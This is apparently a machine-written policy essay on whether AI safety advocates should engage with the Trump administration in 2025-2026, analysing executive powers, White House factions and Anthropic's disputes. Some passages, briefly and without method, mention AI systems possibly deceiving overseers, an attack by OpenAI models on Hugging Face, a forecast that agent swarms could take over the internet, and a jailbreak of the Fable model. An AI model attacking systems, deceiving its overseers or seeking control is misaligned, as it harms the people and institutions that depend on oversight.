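# Engaging a hostile US executive on AI safety: the arguments, the precedents and the costs

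## The administration, its powers over AI, and the advocates

Since Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, people who want stronger safeguards on advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed about how far to work with his administration. The executive consists of the president, the White House staff, and the departments and agencies under them. For much of the past two years it has been a hostile executive, meaning one whose stated priorities conflict with AI safety goals or that treats people who hold those goals as opponents. Many advocates of safeguards also oppose the administration for reasons unrelated to AI. But Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so the executive controls most of what the federal government can do about the technology.

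### What the advocates fear and ask for

AI safety advocates are researchers, non-profit groups, funders and writers who press for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They fear misuse, because anyone who gets hold of a model that can find flaws in software or help make a pathogen gains that ability. They also fear loss of control. Developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced, so a capable enough system might deceive its overseers or act against them.

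For years the second fear rested mostly on argument and laboratory experiments. It now has incidents to point to, among them an attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited that attack in September when he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That is a forecast by the head of a company that sells such systems, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. (Huang sells the chips.)

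The advocates ask for three things: tests of a model before its release, audits by people the developer does not control, and some limit on the pace of development. They disagree most about the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want an international halt to development. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, is best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed the same year. The non-profit METR measures what frontier models can do on their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes weekly about the policy disputes, and the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of the field.

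Some people outside this circle share particular demands. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who did so in Biden's, jointly called for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims by independent bodies under government oversight, as The Week's *AI* recounts. On the right, the campaign group Humans First led a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies urged the government to vet all AI models before release, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

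In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on a planned AI strategy. The replies, summarised by the law and policy journal Just Security, show what the more conventional groups wanted from this administration at the start. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted a clear legal definition of frontier AI and a programme of simulated AI emergencies that developers would have to join. Two Washington research centres, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a national database of AI incidents. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the federal AI testing institute and give it a basis in law. These requests were modest, and nearly every submission cited competition with China. The companies that argue for safety measures also have commercial interests, and Anthropic also asked for 50 additional gigawatts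 of power for the AI industry by 2027.

### The administration's position, 2025 to 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had directed developers to test powerful models and share the results with the government before release. Three days later he signed a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation may want to crush their competitors. That June the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* sets out this sequence; the columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

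The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the White House's website, describes a race for "global dominance" and gives the plan three pillars of faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, having until then kept the chips from China. As late as 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that would have left US companies largely free.

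On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to find vulnerabilities in software, and restricted it to selected companies. Three days later, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, and on 17 April the White House received Amodei. By early May officials were discussing government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked under Biden. After returning from a summit in Beijing that month, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

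Commentators offered several causes for this turn. A piece in The Verge, excerpted in The Week, listed Mythos, new AI rules in other countries, and the departure in March of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI "czar". Voters were also souring on AI and data centres. Mythos best fits the timing, because it came only 18 days after the hands-off framework and nothing else changed as fast. Sacks's departure explains less than it seems to, because he later stopped the first version of the order. Trump signed a thinner version on 2 June.

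The September reversal changed the administration's tone more than the law. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's suspicion in Paris that the leading companies want regulation in order to crush their rivals. If regulation would ruin them, that is not why they are asking for it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) argues that Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its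 allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments.

Yet on 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies on internal and external reviews of their work. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. The same day, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence"; he prefers "super intelligence". On 4 October he named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in the middle of the month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

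As of December 2026, developers submit frontier models for federal review voluntarily, and the president opposes a slowdown. The task force has 120 days from its start to report, so its report is due around February 2027. On 3 December it met the accord's signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Congress elected in November, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes office in January.

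### What the executive can do without Congress

Even without a general AI law, the executive has a good deal of power over AI, most of it from statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

- Executive orders direct federal agencies. The president can use one to set up a review process, create a task force or tell a department how to apply powers it already has. An order cannot place a new duty on a private company unless some statute supports it: Biden's reporting requirement leaned on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950. And orders are fragile, since a successor can revoke them on the first day.
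- Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which technology may leave the country and who may receive it. The power loosens as easily as it tightens. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. In June 2026 the executive used export controls on Anthropic's models themselves.
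- Procurement gives the government a customer's power to set terms, which is considerable when the customer is the Pentagon. Eight companies have signed agreements with it for "lawful operational use" of their AI. Anthropic refused to accept all lawful uses, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems and that restricts its use in government work.
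- Federal testing runs through the Commerce centre. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary agreements in spring 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing of this kind gives officials early knowledge of what a model can do. It gives them no legal power to stop a release.
- Lawsuits are the executive's main weapon against state AI laws. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an order does not strike a law down. The government has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Broad preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, needs Congress.
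- The veto allows the president to block a bill unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him: 290 members of the House and 67 senators, if all of them vote. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56. An AI bill that Trump rejects would therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat backed it.
- Public and private pressure needs no legal authority at all. Officials have leaned on Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. In November, after a scandal over Huang's affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and the board did.

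Most of these powers can serve safety or work against it. The administration could punish a company through the testing that advocates want. Platformer notes that critics of pre-release review worry the administration would hold back models whose output it considers "woke", or trade approval for favours.

### Who decides

The Super Intelligence Force formally reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Under its charter, the group is to review AI risks and how government learns of breaches and hacks, and to recommend improvements "under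 existing authorities", according to *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar* (2026), which leaves little room for proposals that need a new law.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer by training. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, later served as a federal prosecutor in New York, and became intelligence director on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). He calls AI a national security issue and rejects a pause because, he says, other countries would carry on. Some advocates had hoped that a security official would favour slowing down, and Clayton does not, but his remit includes the incident reporting that several of them asked for.

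Officials below the president disagree about how much oversight to have. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, have often pushed for more scrutiny. Bessent is specifically concerned about AI-led attacks on the banking system. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that these officials meet almost daily to discuss possible guardrails and hold regular calls with Altman and with Anthropic executives.

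Their opponents are the tech right, the investors and officials around the administration who favour fast development and light regulation. Sacks is its central figure. He says a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" is trying to alarm the public. After leaving the czar's post he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. KUNR reports that he has backed the idea of a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with everything else known of his position. The post it quotes, telling AI company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", reads more naturally as an invitation to slow down on their own, without government involvement. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also urge Trump to regulate lightly.

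The populist right pushes in the opposite direction. This part of the president's coalition distrusts large technology companies and fears what AI will do to work, families and human control. It produced the Humans First letter and some of the anger at data centres that has put the administration at odds with its own voters. Its strength lies outside the government, and none of the task force's four leaders obviously represents it.

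The departments have interests of their own. Commerce reviews frontier models for risks and also issues the licences that determine how many AI chips China may buy. By October, its reviews had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Michael, at the Pentagon, is wary of a slowdown and of rules that might reduce competition. The National Security Agency, part of the same department, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products even as other officials worked to remove Anthropic's models from government. Kupor told Curi that a fixed regulatory scheme could have unintended consequences and that different agencies might end up regulating different parts of AI.

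All of these people are competing to persuade Trump, and their titles have been a poor guide to who succeeds. By May 2026, a White House team had spent months negotiating an order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Sacks had given up the czar's job two months earlier, but he telephoned Trump at the last minute, according to what Wiles told others, and Trump dropped the order. Bessent and Wiles then talked him into the slimmer June order. Later Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk, none of whom held a government post, told the president they objected to a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled.

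## What engagement means and how it differs from endorsement

Engagement means dealing with officials in order to change what they do, whether through advice, technical work, support for a measure or a bargain. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk were engaging with the executive when they told Trump that they objected to an industry-funded regulator. A company that sells software to the government and wants only to be paid is not engaging, because it lacks that purpose. Neither is a critic who wants a different policy but speaks only to the public, because the critic has no contact with officials. Engaging with officials doesn't require approving of them. An advocate can engage with an official they despise, and millions of people approve of the president without trying to change anything he does.

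### From technical service to alliance

The forms of engagement differ in how far they tie an advocate's name and future conduct to the officials, which is not the same as how much work they take. From the least commitment to the most, they are:

- Technical service, which means doing work that officials need, such as testing a model or taking a government post. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes one such arrangement, set up under the AI Action Plan to protect companies from AI security risks. A tester lends the government skill and need say nothing in public about the president.
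- Private advice. On 15 September 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed AI safety risks remotely with Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Outsiders can rarely check what an adviser said, so privacy protects candour and hides flattery equally well.
- Public support for one measure. In Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company applauded faster permits for data centres and, in the same text, called strict export controls and transparency standards crucial next steps.
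- A bargain, in which each side gives up something it would otherwise keep. In April 2026 the Treasury and other agencies wanted model access to Mythos, and two sources expected a deal soon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A bargain commits an advocate more than a statement does because the advocate has to keep its side afterwards.
- Public alliance, which means backing officials or their party across the board, including on matters that have nothing to do with AI. Money for a party's campaigns is the plainest sign of it.

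Advocates who oppose the executive have three main tools. They can criticize it publicly to influence voters and the press. They can sue, asking a judge to order officials to act or to stop. They can also refuse to cooperate, withholding something that officials want. For example, a company can refuse the Pentagon's contract terms or decline to submit a model for voluntary review, and an adviser can resign. Advocates can use these tools alongside engagement, and Anthropic has used all of them in a single year.

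### Endorsement, appeasement and capture

Endorsement is public approval of an official, a party or a policy. Public support for one measure is therefore a narrow endorsement, and the dispute is usually over whether the approval extends to the president behind it. One test is whether the advocate would have said the same thing in the same words if a Democratic president had announced the measure. Anthropic's praise for faster permits passes this test, because the company had told the White House months earlier that it wanted them, but a large donation to the Republicans' Senate campaign would not.

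Appeasement is giving way to avoid punishment. An advocate appeases officials only if it gets nothing for a concession except relief from a penalty those officials imposed or threatened, and would not have made the concession on its merits. The first condition distinguishes appeasement from a bargain, which leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other. The second excludes sensible corrections made under pressure.

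When Sacks was AI czar, he accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". Amodei answered with a long statement that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported American leadership. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* calls these obvious positions for the head of an American AI company. If so, he conceded nothing of substance, and his statement is better described as reassurance.

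The June 2026 dispute over export controls is harder to classify. The controls forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the flaw that worried officials, but the Commerce testing centre and the National Security Agency demanded further fixes, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The company ended roughly where it began, free to offer the same models as before, so the first condition holds. The second depends on whether the extra fixes were worth making. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same flaw, which suggests that officials singled Anthropic out but does not show that the flaw was harmless.

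Capture means coming to serve the other side's ends, and it can happen without anyone giving way at a particular moment. A captured adviser may be entirely sincere, so its conduct is a better guide than its stated motives. It helps to check whether the adviser has quietly dropped requests that the officials never answered, and when it last did something they disliked even though it hurt its own interests. An adviser that has met them regularly for a year and can point to no such occasion has probably been captured.

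Companies can capture governments too. Alberto argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the June executive order looks in practice like a general version of what Anthropic already did, and that it favours the few largest developers. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the order, but anyone alarmed by Mythos might have proposed government review before release, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the company wrote the policy for its own benefit.

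### Three kinds of hostility

An executive can be hostile to the policy goals of AI safety advocates, to particular people or firms, or to any limit on its own power. Advocates who misjudge the kind of hostility they face will waste their effort.

Trump's dismissal of AI risks as a hoax is hostility to the goals, but it rests partly on beliefs, which evidence can change. Officials can also change their position because of something they already care about. Bessent came to favour more scrutiny out of concern for the banks, and nobody had to persuade him that AI might cause human extinction. It therefore makes sense to bring evidence and to look for measures that serve a goal the official already has.

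A better argument does little good when the listener is hostile to the person or firm making it. Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it would not go along with his agenda, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources relayed by TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. In June officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent order on cybersecurity, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the dispute largely to poor communication. It may help if a different person or organisation makes the same request.

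Anthropic has spent heavily on engagement. Its quarterly lobbying spending rose from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025, and it hired Harrison Fields, a former Trump deputy press secretary, as a consultant, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. Fields says he is not on its staff and does not lobby for it. Non-profits can do something similar. The Center for AI Safety set up a Frontier Security Institute and made Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Commerce secretary, its chief operating officer, according to the center's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*.

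Evidence and new messengers do little to overcome hostility to limits as such. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms as an infringement on the military's authority, an objection that would apply to almost any restriction a supplier might propose. Trump's claim that his presidency is the only guardrail AI needs is a similar objection. In these cases, advocates need a court, Congress or a state to impose or uphold a limit without the executive's consent. The alternative is to recast the limit as a tool that officials control, such as government testing, and accept that they may choose not to use it.

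Anthropic's relations with the government in 2026 fit this division fairly well. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said he no longer saw the company as a threat, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. By September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic," but the Pentagon said that month that its stance had not changed. Better relations had ended the dispute with Commerce but not the one over military authority. This is evidence from only one company, though, and the kinds of hostility overlapped, because some people at the Pentagon had also come to loathe Amodei personally.

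### Why the threat to leave can strengthen a voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). He described two responses to an organisation that is going wrong, which are exit (leaving it) and voice (speaking up in the hope of putting it right). Private advice and public criticism are both voice, while resigning or refusing to supply a model is exit.

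Advisers who speak up often have more influence when they could also leave. Suppose an adviser asks an official for something. The threat of leaving gives the official a reason to agree only if what he would lose from the adviser's departure, multiplied by how likely he thinks a refusal is to cause it, is greater than what he would lose by agreeing. If the adviser will obviously never leave, that probability is zero, and the official can refuse without risking the adviser's departure.

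Leverage over officials varies a great deal. In April one US official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, so those agencies stood to lose something if the company withdrew. A policy researcher whom officials could replace within a week has no such leverage.

The threat to leave works best on officials who disagree with the adviser about policy but need the adviser's help. An official who dislikes the adviser personally may have a negative L, because he would be glad to see the adviser go, and the threat then gives him a reason to refuse. For an official who rejects all limits on the executive, C is so large that hardly any departure could outweigh it.

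Officials who resign can no longer use the threat of resignation. Hirschman found that voice was "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members left, as happened with Nigeria's railways and with public schools. If every official who worries about AI risk resigns, the people who remain will raise the subject less. Yet officials can also stay too long. Hirschman noted the "extreme reluctance" of Americans in public office to resign in protest, and where everybody expects that reluctance, the perceived chance of resignation is close to zero from the start. Adelman's *Listen Closely* gives the example of James Mattis, who served as Trump's defence secretary for two years despite profound disagreements and then resigned.

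An adviser can avoid both errors by deciding beforehand what would justify leaving and telling the officials privately. A public ultimatum is riskier, because an official who then gives in looks weak, which raises C.

### Three hard cases

In April, Amodei met Wiles at the White House while Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's designation. These actions were compatible because the executive is not a single actor. Axios reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other departments, so Anthropic was privately advising one part of the government while fighting another in court. It did not drop the suit in exchange for the meeting, which would have been a sign of appeasement, and in its statement afterwards it described shared priorities without praising the president. Alberto thinks the quarrel was staged, like professional wrestling,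 and that both sides profited. But he was writing in early June, before the export controls took the company's best models offline for nearly three weeks later that month. Such a large disruption makes it less likely that the quarrel was staged.

Tom Brown's conduct is harder to classify. Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, emerged in Washington only in the summer of 2026. He spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross on the weekend after the controls began. A source told Axios that Brown's technical knowledge let him go through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The same source denied that he had replaced Amodei. The models returned on 1 July.

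On 2 September Lutnick presented Brown to a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The programme also billed Huang, Altman and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). Brown told the ministers, "I really love Trump's post", referring to one that praised data centres as a source of prosperity. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he added that data centres bring jobs, taxes and more power to the grid, and highlighted Anthropic's support for the administration's ratepayer pledge.

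The substance of Brown's statement passes the test of changing the president's name, because Anthropic needs data centres and had asked for more power for them the year before. The wording fails it, because Brown praised Trump's message as well as a policy. Tangermann's *Agnus Amodei* describes a leaked memo from about six months earlier in which Amodei criticised the president for accepting "dictator-style" praise from other AI leaders. Brown also chose to speak about data centres, to which Americans had become much more hostile within months, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*.

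It is less clear whether the praise was also appeasement. The controls had ended two months earlier, so it cannot have been given directly in exchange for lifting them, though it may have been meant to protect against the next dispute. Lutnick spoke as if he had won: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." But Anthropic was not captured. Ten days after Brown's appearance, Amodei published the essay that provoked Trump's "hoax" post, and three days after that Brown was discussing the same risks with Lutnick and Michael.

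Brown himself has gone further than his company, Anthropic, whose employee-funded political committee backs candidates of both parties. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Brown and his wife privately call themselves allies of the Republican party, and finds that his few earlier federal donations, from $35 to $2,900, all went to Democrats or to Bernie Sanders. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown has since given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican campaign group. Shultz is a hostile critic, but the sums come from public filings, and they amount to an alliance with the party.

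A researcher who opposes the president can take a job at the federal testing centre without endorsing anyone, because the work is technical and the centre tested models under Biden too. Officials may still turn such a person away. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, and he was out within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed by MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official was vaguer, saying that the department thanked Burns and had gone in a different direction. Neither account attributes his removal to his views on Trump.

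A researcher who did get into the centre would have more reason to worry about capture. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Someone who joined in the spring to give the public independent findings would by then have been producing them only for officials, even though their own opinions hadn't changed, and would probably have a reason to resign. A researcher who joined so that officials would know what a model can do before its release might reasonably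 stay.

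## The argument for engaging, premise by premise

A researcher who joins the testing centre under a president they oppose is acting on an argument that several writers made after the 2024 election. It has five premises:

1. Developers may build the most consequential AI systems during this presidency.
2. The executive can act sooner and more directly than anyone else.
3. Its position can move, because its factions disagree.
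4. Advocates can help to move it.
5. If they stay away, worse-informed people will fill the gap.

The conclusion is that advocates should engage even if they oppose the administration on everything else. The premises don't quite prove this, since engaging also has costs, but if all five are true, those costs would have to be large to outweigh the benefits. Most of the writers defended only some of the premises, and some premises have held up better than others.

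### The systems built before 2029

Dean Ball made the case for the first premise in November 2024, before he went to work in Trump's White House. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he saw "a reasonably high chance" that Trump would be president when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Ball was more confident of the weaker claim that AI would progress faster in Trump's second term than ever before.

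The weaker claim looks right so far. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos in April 2026 and found it a "step up" over earlier systems, according to Newsmax's *White House, Anthropic Discuss Risks of AI* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a model that was almost as capable by late May. Whether anyone will build AGI before the term ends in January 2029 is still open.

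The premise doesn't depend on AGI, though. This presidency could be decisive mainly because officials are now inventing their first procedures for models that can do serious damage, and later presidents may inherit them. The strength of its models isn't enough to make it decisive, since systems built in the 2030s will probably outdo anything that exists in 2029. David Sacks evidently expected later presidents to inherit the procedures. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he objected to the voluntary review in the abandoned May 2026 order partly because a future administration could easily make it compulsory. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, so advocates can't count on a procedure outliving the president who signed it.

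How strongly the premise supports engagement depends on how likely it is that the decisive choices about AI fall before January 2029. Suppose an advocate puts the chance at 30%, and that engagement helps only if the choices fall before then, while the trust it loses matters only if they don't. Engaging is then worthwhile if the gain is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times the loss. At 10%, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. Two people who agree about everything the administration has done can therefore disagree about working with it because they expect powerful AI at different times.

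Trust that advocates have lost on the left could matter well within this presidency, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027, two years before the term ends. Early in 2025, some advocates who shared Ball's urgency warned against alienating the left, and gave Democrats about a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate.

### The speed of the executive

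On 11 June 2026, during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned a vulnerability his team had found. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he told Bessent the same day about a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of Anthropic's Fable model. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

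No legislature could have done that in a day. By NPR's (2025) count, states had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, but many of those concern deepfakes, and none lets a governor switch off a frontier model overnight. Developers, however, can act sooner than the executive. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos in April, before officials had decided what to do about it. So the premise is true if "anyone else" means Congress and the states, but false if it includes the companies.

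Advocates also have little control over what officials do with a warning. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, yet the directive covered only Anthropic's. Jassy runs a company with its own interests in AI, but a non-profit researcher with the same evidence would have had no more say over how officials used it. The executive was already treating developers unevenly in May. Kahn notes that officials blocked Anthropic from widening access to Mythos and did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's similar model.

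Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies must satisfy standards that officials devise in secret. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, but advocates of regulation have reason to worry too. Most of them want a general rule, and the executive can act in a day partly because it doesn't have to write one first.

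### Factions that disagree

Anton Leicht gave the fullest account of the administration's divisions in *The Devil You Know*, an essay from the second half of 2025. He argued that the tech right had influence but little lasting power. It brought the president expertise, money and business ties, but no bloc of voters in important states, so it could win only on subjects that most voters ignored. As voters came to care about AI, he argued, the tech right would lose ground to the populist right.

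Leicht nonetheless advised safety advocates not to hurry this along. He thought the likely replacements had a "spurious-at-best" grasp of the technology, and that under them AI policy would cut off friendly countries, slow the economy's use of AI and push development into secrecy. While the tech right remained, the coalition would stay divided, and outsiders could use one camp to derail the other. (He also wanted the two sides to trade federal preemption for safety rules.)

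The White House was divided over AI. By May 2026 senior officials there were describing three camps to Politico, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks wanted light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. Bessent and Wiles, in the middle, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

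Policy also shifted. In February Trump said of Anthropic that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Axios reported that by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain risk designation and use Mythos.

Leicht's forecast that populists would replace the tech right has been less accurate. Sacks left the czar's job in March, but finance and security officials gained influence instead. In October the AI portfolio went to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Leicht had raised a similar possibility in a footnote, writing that a security "warning shot" might move AI to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, "but you can't plan for that." The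 footnote was more accurate than the main text, although Treasury and Commerce gained more than either body he named. The secrecy he feared from populists came under these officials instead, when the June order created a classified process for testing models.

Leicht correctly doubted that removing the tech right would bring back limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China, because Jensen Huang had his own relationship with the president. By May, Sacks had left his job as AI czar, and the Commerce Department had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers.

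It is less clear that the division helps advocates. Leicht's word "derail" is apt, because blocking action by a divided administration is easier than getting it to act. Several officials have to agree, and keep agreeing, to set up a review process, but Sacks stopped it with one telephone call, days after indicating that he would not oppose it. Division helps advocates when they want to block something, such as the moratorium on state AI laws that some of Trump's allies fought in 2025, but they mostly want new measures.

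Some of the quarrels are also about who is in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash in which Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that tensions between Commerce and the White House technology office continued behind the scenes of a summit in September. An advocate can offer to help either side in such a dispute, but either side can win without changing its policy.

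### How advocates hoped to move it

Ball's essay gave a reason to expect Republicans to listen. He thought they were better placed than Democrats to take a narrow set of major risks seriously, because the Biden administration had tied AI risk to nearly every other progressive cause. His example was a federal risk-management guide that advised developers to consult outside groups about equity and the environment, among other things. He believed this had turned many Republicans against AI safety. He suggested that a Republican administration might instead hire good technical people and let them study catastrophic risks. Ball presented this as an opportunity that would take effort and probably compromise, and said he was not making a prediction.

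About half of this opportunity has come about. The June 2026 order deals with a narrow class of models and a specific danger, but the Trump administration ties AI to its own unrelated causes. Officials have held Anthropic's supposed "wokeness" and its Biden-era staff against it. The White House also removed Collin Burns from the testing centre because of his former employer, which is the opposite of hiring good technical people and leaving them alone.

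AE Studio, a company that researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), tried this approach. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published after the election, describes the company's months of meetings with representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Its staff began with technical basics, such as how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model, and added examples of poor security at the leading developers and of China's theft of intellectual property. They waited to propose policies until their listeners had absorbed the idea. The listeners then began to suggest their own measures, including more money for the federal testing institute.

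This is encouraging but weak evidence. AE Studio judged its own work, named none of the people it met and did not compare its approach with others. It also admitted that it does the kind of research it urged lawmakers to fund. More importantly for this argument, the people it describes meeting worked in Congress or at think tanks, so their interest is little evidence of how the White House would respond.

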